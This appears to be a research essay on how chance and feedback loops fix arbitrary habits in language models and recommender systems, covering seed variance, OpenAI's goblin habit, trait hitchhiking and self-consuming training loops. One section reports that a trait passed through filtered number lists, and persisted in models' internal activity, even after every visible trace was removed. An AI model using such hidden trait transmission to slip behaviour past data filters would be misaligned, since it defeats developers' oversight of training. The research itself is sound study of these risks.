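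The test also depends on what changes between the runs. Suppose developers collect 100 comparisons from a population that prefers coffee to tea by 51 to 49. Tea gets the majority in about 38% of such samples. With a small β, tea could then become the dominant answer by luck, and all the runs that reused those comparisons would still tend to agree on it. With 10,000 comparisons, the chance of a majority for tea falls to about 2%. More data makes this sampling error less likely but leaves typicality bias in place, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out.

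Each row of the table adds one more change to those above it.

| What differs between runs | Luck that the comparison can reveal | Luck that the runs still share |
|---|---|---|
| The answers the policy samples | Which answers earned early rewards | The reward model, the ratings and the starting model |
| The reward model's random seed | How the reward model scores unfamiliar answers | The ratings and the starting model |
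| The ratings | Which raters and answers were in the sample | The starting model |
| The starting model's random seed | How that model's first parameters and order of texts shaped it | The choice of texts |

A habit can therefore recur in every preference-training run and still be an accident of the starting model.

### How much random seeds matter

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of starting models, covers 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes. The runs differed in their initial parameters and in the order and grouping of the training texts. Accuracy was generally consistent among models of the same size, except for two of the largest models, which both had sudden jumps in error during training.

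Runs with similar scores often gave different answers. On two sets of science questions, agreement between runs was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If answers are spread evenly across four options, two runs would choose the same one about 62% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from guessing, since the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

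Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found evidence of both luck and shared causes in *Helping or Herding?*, a study of reward models. They pretrained five models of each size with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. On data like that used in training, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But when each picked the best of 16 outputs, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and chatbot replies. Random picks would disagree 94% of the time, so the reward models' preferences still had a good deal in common.

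Training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, and training for helpfulness made assistants overuse formulaic answer formats. Averaging the scores of several reward models did not remove these faults, because all the models made similar errors. In this study, luck influenced which particular answer ranked highest, but the general style had causes that would recur.

Newer studies of reinforcement learning suggest that chance has more effect on traits the reward doesn't depend on. *QLPO* (2026) reports three GRPO runs of a model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy averaged 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while answer length averaged 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076, or 12% of the mean. A smaller model showed the same pattern. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but they suggest that separate runs can produce equally accurate models whose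 answers differ noticeably in length.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* found that, in its experiments on political preferences, training directly on a fixed set of comparisons generally made results less sensitive to the random seed. GRPO may add randomness because each run samples its own answers, and its rewards depend on them. This fits the account of chance amplification in GRPO, although the effect of combining the two methods varied between models.

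Researchers who compare training methods need such reruns too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes retraining with only the seed changed as the control for any claim that one method beats another. In that project, the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. A difference in behaviour between two single runs may therefore have nothing to do with their training methods.

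### When different companies' models agree

Outsiders can't rerun a leading company's training, but they can compare the finished models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers into numerical representations of meaning and measured how similar these were, with a maximum score of 1. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in product descriptions for phone cases.

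Those figures are less striking than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the more than 70 models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. They found that pairs of answers with clearly different ideas also had similarity scores of about 0.7, largely because they responded to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of answers by one model to the same request scored above 0.8, so some of the convergence is real.

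The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The rest included sculptors, pickpockets, trains and glaciers. Models from three companies are unlikely to have settled on the same metaphor by independent chance. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study has a reliable sample of human answers, so the models may be using a popular metaphor about as often as people do.

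Language models' tendency to write about lighthouse keepers is harder to attribute to human culture. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, for 20,000 stories without specifying a subject. Just over half of the stories featured a lighthouse. At least one of eleven words, including "lighthouse", "keeper" and the names Elias, Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in contemporary novels.

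The Allen Institute publishes the training data of its model, OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The eleven words were rare in the web text used for pretraining. In the later training data, 3,053 of 78,958 stories, or just under 4%, contained at least one of the words. The share was 3% in the example answers, 8% in the preferred answers from comparisons and 11% in the data for reinforcement learning.

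A slight preference and a small β could produce a rise from 4% of training stories to 88% of generated ones. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in the other stories, and so towards harmless tales of clockmakers and lighthouses. If so, a rerun of OLMo 3 should produce lighthouse stories again. Retraining the model without those 3,053 stories would test more directly where the lighthouses come from.

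### Why companies are not parallel worlds

Listeners in a Music Lab world saw only the downloads from their own world. If listeners in all eight worlds had seen the first world's chart, the same song might have become a hit in every world because of a few early listeners in the first. AI companies are in a similar position if they buy ratings from the same suppliers, use the same public datasets or train on text from other companies' models. If four models got a habit from the same source, they count as one observation of how the habit began.

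The lighthouse could therefore still be an accident. One early model may have started using it by chance, and its stories may then have entered every developer's training data. Hamilton and Mimno found the eleven words in preference data that they think was probably used to train all current models. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that shared data and contamination with model-written text might explain the convergence, but they did not test either.

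Some evidence suggests that such contamination is possible. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) tracks two names that language models favour for invented characters, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The names appear together in a military video, in an audio drama about therapists, and as volcano experts on an educational website with an AI-written staff page. Any company that collects text from the web may pick them up.

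Similarity between unrelated models is also weak evidence about any particular cause. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), models from three families had to list words as different from one another as possible, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were common choices in all three. Shared training text could explain this, or those words could simply be good answers to the task. A company could learn more by training the same model several times on text from before chatbots became common, with new seeds and newly collected ratings each time.

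## How a habit passes from one model version to the next

Companies build each new model partly from the outputs of earlier ones, so a habit can pass from one version to the next through the training data. The best-documented case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces how the models behind ChatGPT began mentioning goblins in answers that had nothing to do with them.

### The Nerdy personality

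OpenAI first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to add both words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither word was common enough to cause much concern.

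The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 and was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose for the model. Nerdy's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message, included a direction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response without the personality.

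A playful prompt might produce some goblins without any special training, so OpenAI took outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared their scores with those of other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference, but even a slight preference can produce a dominant habit if training reinforces it for long enough.

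The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For instance, if the rate under the prompt had doubled from 4% to 8%, the rate elsewhere might have doubled from 0.05% to 0.1%. The same parameters produce answers with and without the prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely in one context can easily make it more likely in others.

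### From rewarded outputs to training data

OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the outputs that the model produces during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those outputs as example answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
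5. The model becomes even more inclined to use the word.

The first three steps can happen within a single training run. The fourth can pass the habit to a later version, which may learn the word from the examples even if training no longer rewards it.

The evidence is better for the first half of the loop than for the second. OpenAI measured what the reward favoured and saw mentions rise during training. It also found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with excessive mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. But it did not report training a second GPT-5.5 without those examples, so outsiders can't tell how much of the habit they caused.

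GPT-5.5 had the habit because its training began before OpenAI found the source. It launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. It may have learned this from the inherited examples, from a reward still in use during its training, or from both.

### The repair

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop could have happened without any change to the model. If responses to former Nerdy users had then mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds.

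For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. It suppresses the habit only in Codex and doesn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back.

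### Whether the goblins were an accident

The goblins fit the definition of an arbitrary habit, because OpenAI wanted playful answers, and bad puns or jokes about spacecraft could have served that aim equally well. But sampling luck alone is a poor explanation for them, because the reward favoured creatures across most of the audited datasets. The model also mentioned raccoons, ogres and pigeons, and an accident in the early samples would more easily entrench one word than several, although a model could perhaps generalise from one creature to the rest.

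The audit leaves open whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves. Playful answers may simply have contained more goblins, in which case the word rose along with the playfulness. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and describe it with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology in 1970:

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

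Here *s* is 1 if an output mentions a goblin and 0 if it does not, *T* is the average of *s* over the model's outputs, and *ω* is the factor by which an update changes an output's probability. If 1% of outputs mention goblins and an update makes those outputs 10% more likely on average, the covariance of *ω* and *s* is 0.001, and *T* rises from 1% to 1.1%. The rise is the same whether those outputs were rewarded for mentioning goblins or for something else.

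Soubki and colleagues first tested this on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany quality and rarer if they tended to accompany its absence. The equation also closely tracked changes in how much users' wrong hints swayed the answers of a half-billion-parameter language model trained on arithmetic. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

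The equation holds whether a trait changes by chance or through a systematic bias, so a good fit does not rule out chance. The sign of the covariance is more informative, because chance should raise the trait in some updates and lower it in others, whereas a steady bias keeps moving it in the same direction.

OpenAI could test for hitchhiking by replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in the rewarded outputs and scoring them again. If the scores fell, the reward favoured the word itself.

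Repeating the training would show how much of the goblin habit was due to chance. With the same reward and new samples, goblins would probably return. A more informative rerun would also rebuild the reward from new judgements of what counts as nerdy. If every rebuilt reward favoured goblins, the cause would be something stable, such as an association between nerds and fantasy games. If one favoured goblins, another puns and a third spacecraft, the goblins would be an accident of the first reward that training then amplified. Researchers could measure how much GPT-5.5 inherited through the data by training it with and without the creature examples, with the reward removed from both versions.

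### Words that raters slightly prefer

The word "delve" became notorious as a sign of AI writing, and human raters are the suspected source of its overuse. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for the raters' influence by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before training on human feedback and one from after. Both versions continued 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first version's text and 51.4 times in the second's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 times per million.

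The second version had also learned to follow instructions and had gone through safety training, so the comparison alone does not show that human feedback caused the difference. Juzek and Ward therefore asked people to choose between pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited 400 participants from the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless ones. Participants preferred the abstracts with more of these words, by 52.4% to 47.6%.

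As in the coffee and tea example, a small β could turn this slight preference into a large change. With β at 0.02, the preference would multiply the ratio between the two kinds of abstract by about 120.

It is less certain that the preference exists. Juzek and Ward call it highly significant, but the test behind that claim treats all the ratings as independent, even though each participant could contribute up to 20. Their second analysis accounts for this, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts the result only one and a half standard errors from an even split, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

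When the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, only 46.6% of choices favoured it, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out. Their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), recruited 201 participants from India and found a similar dislike of "delve". People may have learned to recognise these words as signs of AI writing since the original raters did their work. If so, raters can come to dislike a habit once it is conspicuous, but this corrects a model only if developers collect new ratings and train on them.

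### Choosing the best outputs, round after round

People also select training data without meaning to. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger copy of the one they like. A public dataset, JourneyDB, contains only the pictures that users picked. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if each new model learns only from such choices. When people choose among very many candidates, one round changes the model's distribution from *p*ₜ to

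*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) ∝ *p*ₜ(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*))

where *r*(*x*) measures how much people like output *x*. After *t* rounds, the original probabilities have been multiplied by exp(*t* · *r*(*x*)) and rescaled. This is the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/*t*, so every further round has the effect of weakening the penalty.

A hundred rounds would therefore turn the 51 to 49 preference for coffee over tea into near-total dominance. If people chose between only two candidates at a time, the shift would be about half as fast. This can happen without anyone training a reward model or intending to change anything.

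Ferbach and colleagues also prove that in the long run only the best-liked outputs survive, in the proportions they had at the start. Their proof assumes unlimited data. In a small dataset, chance can shift these proportions, and a phrasing with a 1% share has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 examples. Chance therefore matters between versions mostly for habits that appear in few examples.

Fresh data from other sources limits the growth. If half of each training set is selected model output and half is fixed human text split evenly between coffee and tea, coffee's share settles at 51%. If only a tenth is human text, coffee's share settles at about 59%.

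Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, ran such a loop with an image generator that could draw ten kinds of object. A simulated user who liked aeroplanes picked the training images. Aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds, and cats took over when the user liked cats. When 90% of the images in each training set were real photographs, all ten kinds stayed near their original shares. The paper's proof covers only far smaller proportions of model output, so the experiment is better evidence for that result.

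In the takeover that Wei and colleagues describe as lock-in by an initial advantage, the advantage lay in the simulated user's taste, since the generator drew all ten kinds of object about equally often at the start. The selection rule gave an aeroplane roughly 150 times the weight of any other object, and the user's taste drifted only slowly towards what the model produced. Three repeat runs with a related generator followed consistent paths, as expected when a strong preference drives the result.

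In theory, the starting point can matter more. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) analyze a process in which a company filters a model's outputs and the public decides which of the remaining ones to keep. They prove that no such process can preserve variety, give both parties equal influence and make the outcome independent of the starting point all at once. A process may lack any of the three, so the theorem does not imply that early accidents usually decide the result.

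Real data is also a weaker safeguard when someone selects outputs maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator from this.

### Inheritance without selection

A habit that nobody favours usually does not grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or flattery. They then trained a series of new models, each starting from the same original model and learning from the previous one's outputs. The traits mostly persisted or faded. In the experiments where models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials.

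Those exceptions were fragile. In an experiment with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but nearly disappeared by the sixth round when it had learned from 26. Later models in these runs learned from only a few dozen answers each, so chance in the sample is a plausible cause of the difference. When a habit did grow, it also tended to ruin the writing. One model that reached the maximum score for luckiness mostly repeated lucky emojis.

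Traits did grow reliably in one arrangement. Roe and colleagues kept training the same model, each time teaching it to prefer its latest answers to the original model's, so any trait that distinguished the two grew stronger every round. Like the Nerdy reward, this arrangement pushed steadily in one direction. When they instead restarted from the original model each time, the growth mostly vanished.

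A habit can also survive a filter that removes every visible trace of it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a model to name the owl whenever someone asked it to choose an animal. They then had the model continue lists of numbers, discarded any output that contained words, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. After one step, the new model mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers about animals. After ten steps, the figure was still 21.1%. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

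When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving model. A test in one setting can therefore miss an inherited habit. The percentages describe only three chains, and Vo and colleagues chose two of these because most of the chains' outputs passed the filter. Every model in a chain also started from the same original model, and number lists may not pass a preference between models with different starting points.

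*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar problem with Google's Gemini, where one inherited fault was confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove the fault, but having a different model write the answers did. OpenAI's filter for creature words may therefore have missed part of what makes a model mention goblins so often. Removing the reward was probably the more important fix, because the habit should at least stop growing without that reward.

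### Why goblins spread when good behaviour often does not

Developers would like good behaviour to spread as easily as the goblins did. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Goblin mentions grew by a similar factor with and without the Nerdy prompt, but remained far rarer without it. If a model admitted its mistakes in most answers under one prompt and 78 times less often elsewhere, its developers would say the training had generalised poorly. A small rise everywhere is enough for an unwanted word to annoy people, but good behaviour has to appear nearly every time a situation calls for it.

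Honesty and caution also require a model to recognise when they apply, whereas a goblin fits into almost any metaphor. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reports that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough by themselves. Training on explanations of why some actions are better than others carried over more widely, as did training on stories about AIs that behave admirably.

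Well-known cases also give a skewed picture of how often habits spread. OpenAI investigated its models' mentions of goblins because employees and users kept noticing them, and it could count them with a word search. A habit that stayed inside the Nerdy personality would have drawn fewer complaints, and one not tied to a particular word could have spread just as far without anyone noticing.

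## Recommendation systems, where only what is shown earns feedback

OpenAI's developers had to reuse outputs that mentioned goblins before a later model could learn from them. Such reuse is routine in recommendation systems, which decide what users see and then learn from their responses. A system ranks its catalogue, users look mostly at the top, and developers train the next version on a log of users' clicks, views and purchases.

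An item's clicks depend on its place in the ranking as well as its appeal, and a system that treats them as a measure of appeal alone suffers from exposure bias. Tests may not reveal this bias. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a research review, points out that if developers add this feedback to their test data, the test becomes biased too. A new version that finds neglected items will then look less accurate than one that ranks items as the old version did.

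### Two equally good songs

Suppose a music service offers two songs, A and B, and 10% of the people who notice a song click on it. The service happens to list A first, so A gets 90% of the views.

| | Song A | Song B |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 900 | 100 |
| Clicks | 90 | 10 |
| Clicks per view | 10% | 10% |

A system that ranks by clicks treats A as nine times as good as B and lists it first again. The next log is much the same, so A stays ahead, even if a coin toss decided the original order.

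If B is the better song but starts in second place, it gets more clicks than A only if its viewers are more than nine times as likely to click. When the two songs are equally good, the one that is ahead gets 90% of new clicks and the other gets 10%. On the influence curve, this is a jump of 80 percentage points at a bare majority, far larger than any in van de Rijt's long experiment.

Dividing clicks by views removes the error, because both songs then score 10%. But a service usually knows only where an item appeared on the page, and has to estimate how many people noticed it there. If people notice second place a ninth as often as first, each click there should count nine times. If the service underestimates the difference and counts each click only five times, B's 10 clicks become 50, still fewer than A's 90.

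Such a correction doesn't work for a song with no views, because zero clicks divided by zero views is undefined, so the service has to guess the click rate. If it guesses too low, nobody sees the song, and it gets no clicks that could show the guess was wrong. Very few views cause a similar problem. A song with a 10% click rate has a 35% chance of getting no clicks from its first ten viewers, and a song with a 20% click rate still has an 11% chance. A service that permanently drops every song with a score of zero will sometimes drop the better one by chance.

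*The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of ranking songs in a simulation of Music Lab with 50 songs. The first ranked songs by number of downloads. The second estimated how often people downloaded a song after playing it, and combined this with the song's initial appeal, its download count and the visibility of each place in the list. When initial appeal was unrelated to quality, the second method removed nearly all of the unpredictability, and the best song got about ten times as many downloads as the others. When songs were ranked by downloads alone, the best song got very few downloads in some runs.

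Every song started with ten trial listens, which helped the second ranking because no song was completely unknown. Better estimates removed much of the luck, but success was more unequal than under the first ranking because the best song took an even larger share of the market.

### Simulations of the loop

Platforms rarely share their data, so researchers have mostly studied this loop by simulation. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes that the system could not observe directly. An item ranked tenth had only 16% of the pull it would have had if ranked first. Compared with ideal recommendations, a system trained once made users' choices slightly too similar at first, but the effect faded. A system retrained at every step made their choices increasingly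 too similar, without benefiting users. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data reduced the similarity and gave users better items.

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation that began with a million real film ratings. In each of 20 rounds, simulated users picked films from their recommendations, and the system added the picks to its data. With all three algorithms tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the recommendations covered less of the catalogue. Women supplied only a quarter of the original ratings, and their recorded tastes drifted further from their starting point than men's did. However, the simulated users chose films by their rank in the list, regardless of their own tastes, so little in the simulation could have corrected an error.

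A newer simulation, in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), varied how often users followed recommendations instead of choosing for themselves. It used purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music site Last.fm, and retrained eight algorithms every month for two simulated years. With the Amazon data, following recommendations generally made purchases more concentrated. Under the most extreme algorithm, the Gini coefficient, a measure of concentration, was 0.71 when users ignored recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. Under the same algorithm, when users followed 80% of recommendations instead of 20%, purchases of coffee rose by 36% and those of electrical outlets fell by 86%.

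With the Last.fm data, the changes were mild. In both datasets, concentration grew more slowly over time, which suggests the loop has a limit. Each user's choices also narrowed, regardless of how often users followed recommendations. When users chose for themselves, four fifths of their options were generally popular items or ones they had bought or played before, so the set-up probably narrows their choices even without a recommender.

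Chaney and colleagues ran each simulation ten times, and Barlacchi and colleagues ran each of theirs five times. Both used the repetitions to average out chance, so their results don't show how often a different item would have won, only that a loop can make success more unequal.

### Evidence from working platforms

In one playlist recommender, 10% of artists got 80% of the recommendations, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). A feedback loop could produce such a gap, but so could large differences in how many people like each artist. A snapshot of a real catalogue can't show whether a loop is the cause.

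The largest recent experiment found that concentration fell as the recommender improved. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, followed 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix released during that time. The improvements reduced concentration by 5.7% in recommendations and by 1.2% in plays. Concentration here is the sum of the squares of all titles' shares, so it would be 1 if everyone watched the same title. Moderately popular titles gained share from the top 5%, and the share of the least popular half of the catalogue barely changed. Subscribers who got the improvements also watched 0.37% more.

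Aridor and colleagues think that a recommender favors popular items when it has too little data on the alternatives. A better algorithm learns more from the same data, so it does this less often. If so, popularity bias is partly a lack of information that engineers can reduce, and it need not grow with every round of retraining. But the experiment compared a newer recommender with an older one, and both had the feedback loop. All six researchers also worked at Netflix.

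Sharing data between groups can distort such comparisons. In an ordinary test, both versions of a recommender train on everyone's clicks, so the old version can learn from what the new version's users discover. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) reports evidence of this bias on a system with millions of users. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) therefore splits the catalogue as well as the users when measuring the effects of deliberate exploration, so that an item that gains clicks in one group gets no advantage in the other.

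In spring 2022, a Chinese platform with over 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, it gave these videos a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that late-night use rose by 14.75% among these users and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

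Luo and colleagues argue that the system had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The boost supplied the missing evidence, and the system then put more of this content in their feeds. As with the guess about the unseen song, the system's low estimate had persisted because its ranking limited the feedback that could have corrected it.

The effect is surprisingly large for a clip of under thirty seconds. About 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, and the boost stopped after a user's first reminder. If the extra 16% of users account for the whole rise in overall use, each spent roughly a quarter of an hour more per day on the app. A lasting change in their feeds could explain this more easily than the reminder itself. The experiment suggests that the system can undervalue a kind of video for a long time, but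 it did not test whether luck had caused the low estimate.

Other evidence on early boosts is more limited. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) showed simulated shoppers one brand of make-up remover slightly more often for two rounds. The brand's lead in likes over an unboosted run kept widening after the boost ended, but this was one product in one simulation. *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected* (Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg, 2025) used Spotify logs to estimate how listeners influence each other, then simulated the collective effects, but such influence can exist without a recommender.

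### Language models as recommenders

When a chatbot recommends a book or a piece of software, its preferences come largely from text people wrote. A loop arises only if the recommendations change what people write or use, and a later model trains on the result. Most of the evidence covers only these preferences.

For ordinary products, that evidence is mixed. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compares how popular the items are in models' correct and incorrect recommendations, and concludes that the models have a popularity bias. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites research that found less of this bias in language models than in traditional recommenders. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tests 22 models on multiple-choice questions and finds the strongest bias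 when a popular wrong answer is included as a trap. The first and third papers both measure bias at a single moment. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) calls research on the problem underdeveloped.

### Coding assistants

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight older models on Python tasks that didn't name a library (a package of ready-made code). NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The instructions told the models to use some outside library, which may have encouraged this, but other wordings gave similar results. For new projects where speed mattered and Python was a poor choice, the models still used Python 58% of the time and never used Rust, a faster language.

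The tools the models recommended when asked directly only weakly predicted which tools they used. This suggests that habit matters more here than any judgement of which tool is best. The study measured a bias at a single point in time.

In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also write better code in popular languages. Five models attempted 3,011 programming problems in nine languages. The table gives some results for DeepSeek-V3, the most successful of the five.

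| Language | Popularity rank | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 80% |
| C | 3 | 68% |
| Go | 7 | 77% |
| Rust | 13 | 71% |
| Erlang | 46 | 24% |
| Racket | Unranked | 21% |

Popularity clearly matters at the bottom of the table, but Go and Rust did better than the more popular C. The weakest model's success rate for Rust was only 2%. As with Netflix's recommender, a better system may need less data on an option to handle it well, though the rarest options still don't benefit. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gaps may have narrowed.

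Gu and colleagues describe a loop in which developers move to languages that assistants write well, producing more code in those languages for the next model to learn from. They measured the performance gap between languages at one moment and inferred the rest of the loop. Such a loop would resemble Arthur's model of competing technologies, because a language that assistants write well is more useful to developers who rely on them.

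### Citations

Language models also tend to cite papers that are already well known. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examines the real references produced by ten models. The median cited paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in the four fields studied.

That comparison exaggerates the bias, because people's references favour well-cited papers too. Suppose a field has nine papers with 10 citations each and one with 910. The median paper has 10 citations, but 91% of all references go to the last one. A fairer test would compare the models' references with those in human-written papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) cites experiments in which models strongly favoured highly cited papers and amplified human citation biases. These comparisons also measure bias at only one moment.

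Models may agree on which papers to cite even when they see no sign of popularity. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models the real titles and abstracts of 120 papers, with invented author names, random dates and no citation counts. Each request offered 30 papers chosen at random and allowed at most ten citations. The twelve most-cited papers received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, although one of them completed most of the tasks.

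Here a preference shared by the models produced concentration that people might attribute to a loop. The models may have learned from their training text which papers, or which kinds of paper, people cite. Alemohammad and colleagues also repeated the task over 12 rounds, adding model-written papers to the pool each time. Earlier citations never affected which papers appeared later, so this was not a popularity loop. The models' preference did not weaken or strengthen with repetition.

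Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, created a popularity loop. In the experiment, 1,000 AI agents, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, chose one after another which of 114 economics papers to read. Half worked in five communities where each agent saw how often earlier members had chosen each paper. The rest, also in five communities, saw no counts.

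| | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers chosen at least once in any community | 90 | 73 |
| Average Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Average difference between two communities | 7.3% | 10.6% |

The last row gives the proportion of selections that would have to move for two communities' choices to match. The counts made success more unequal and less predictable, as in Music Lab. But choices were already very unequal without them, and the overall rankings with and without counts correlated at 0.95. Most of the concentration therefore came from the agents' shared preferences.

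Early luck still had some effect. Among agents who saw counts, a lead of ten percentage points after the first ten choices was followed by a lead of about three points among the remaining ninety agents. Without counts, the later lead was 0.2 points. The shrinking lead looks more like self-correction than lock-in. In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers five false selections, and later agents selected them 60% of the time, compared with 14% without the head start. These communities had only ten agents each, too few to show whether such a lead would last.

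### Where unpopular options disappear

Chupilkin's agents always saw all 114 papers in random order, so the experiment met van de Rijt's condition that unpopular options stay available. Other systems meet this condition to different degrees.

| System | Can users choose an option that the system leaves out? | How choices affect later recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Music Lab's ranked list | Every song stays on the page | Counts and order change at once |
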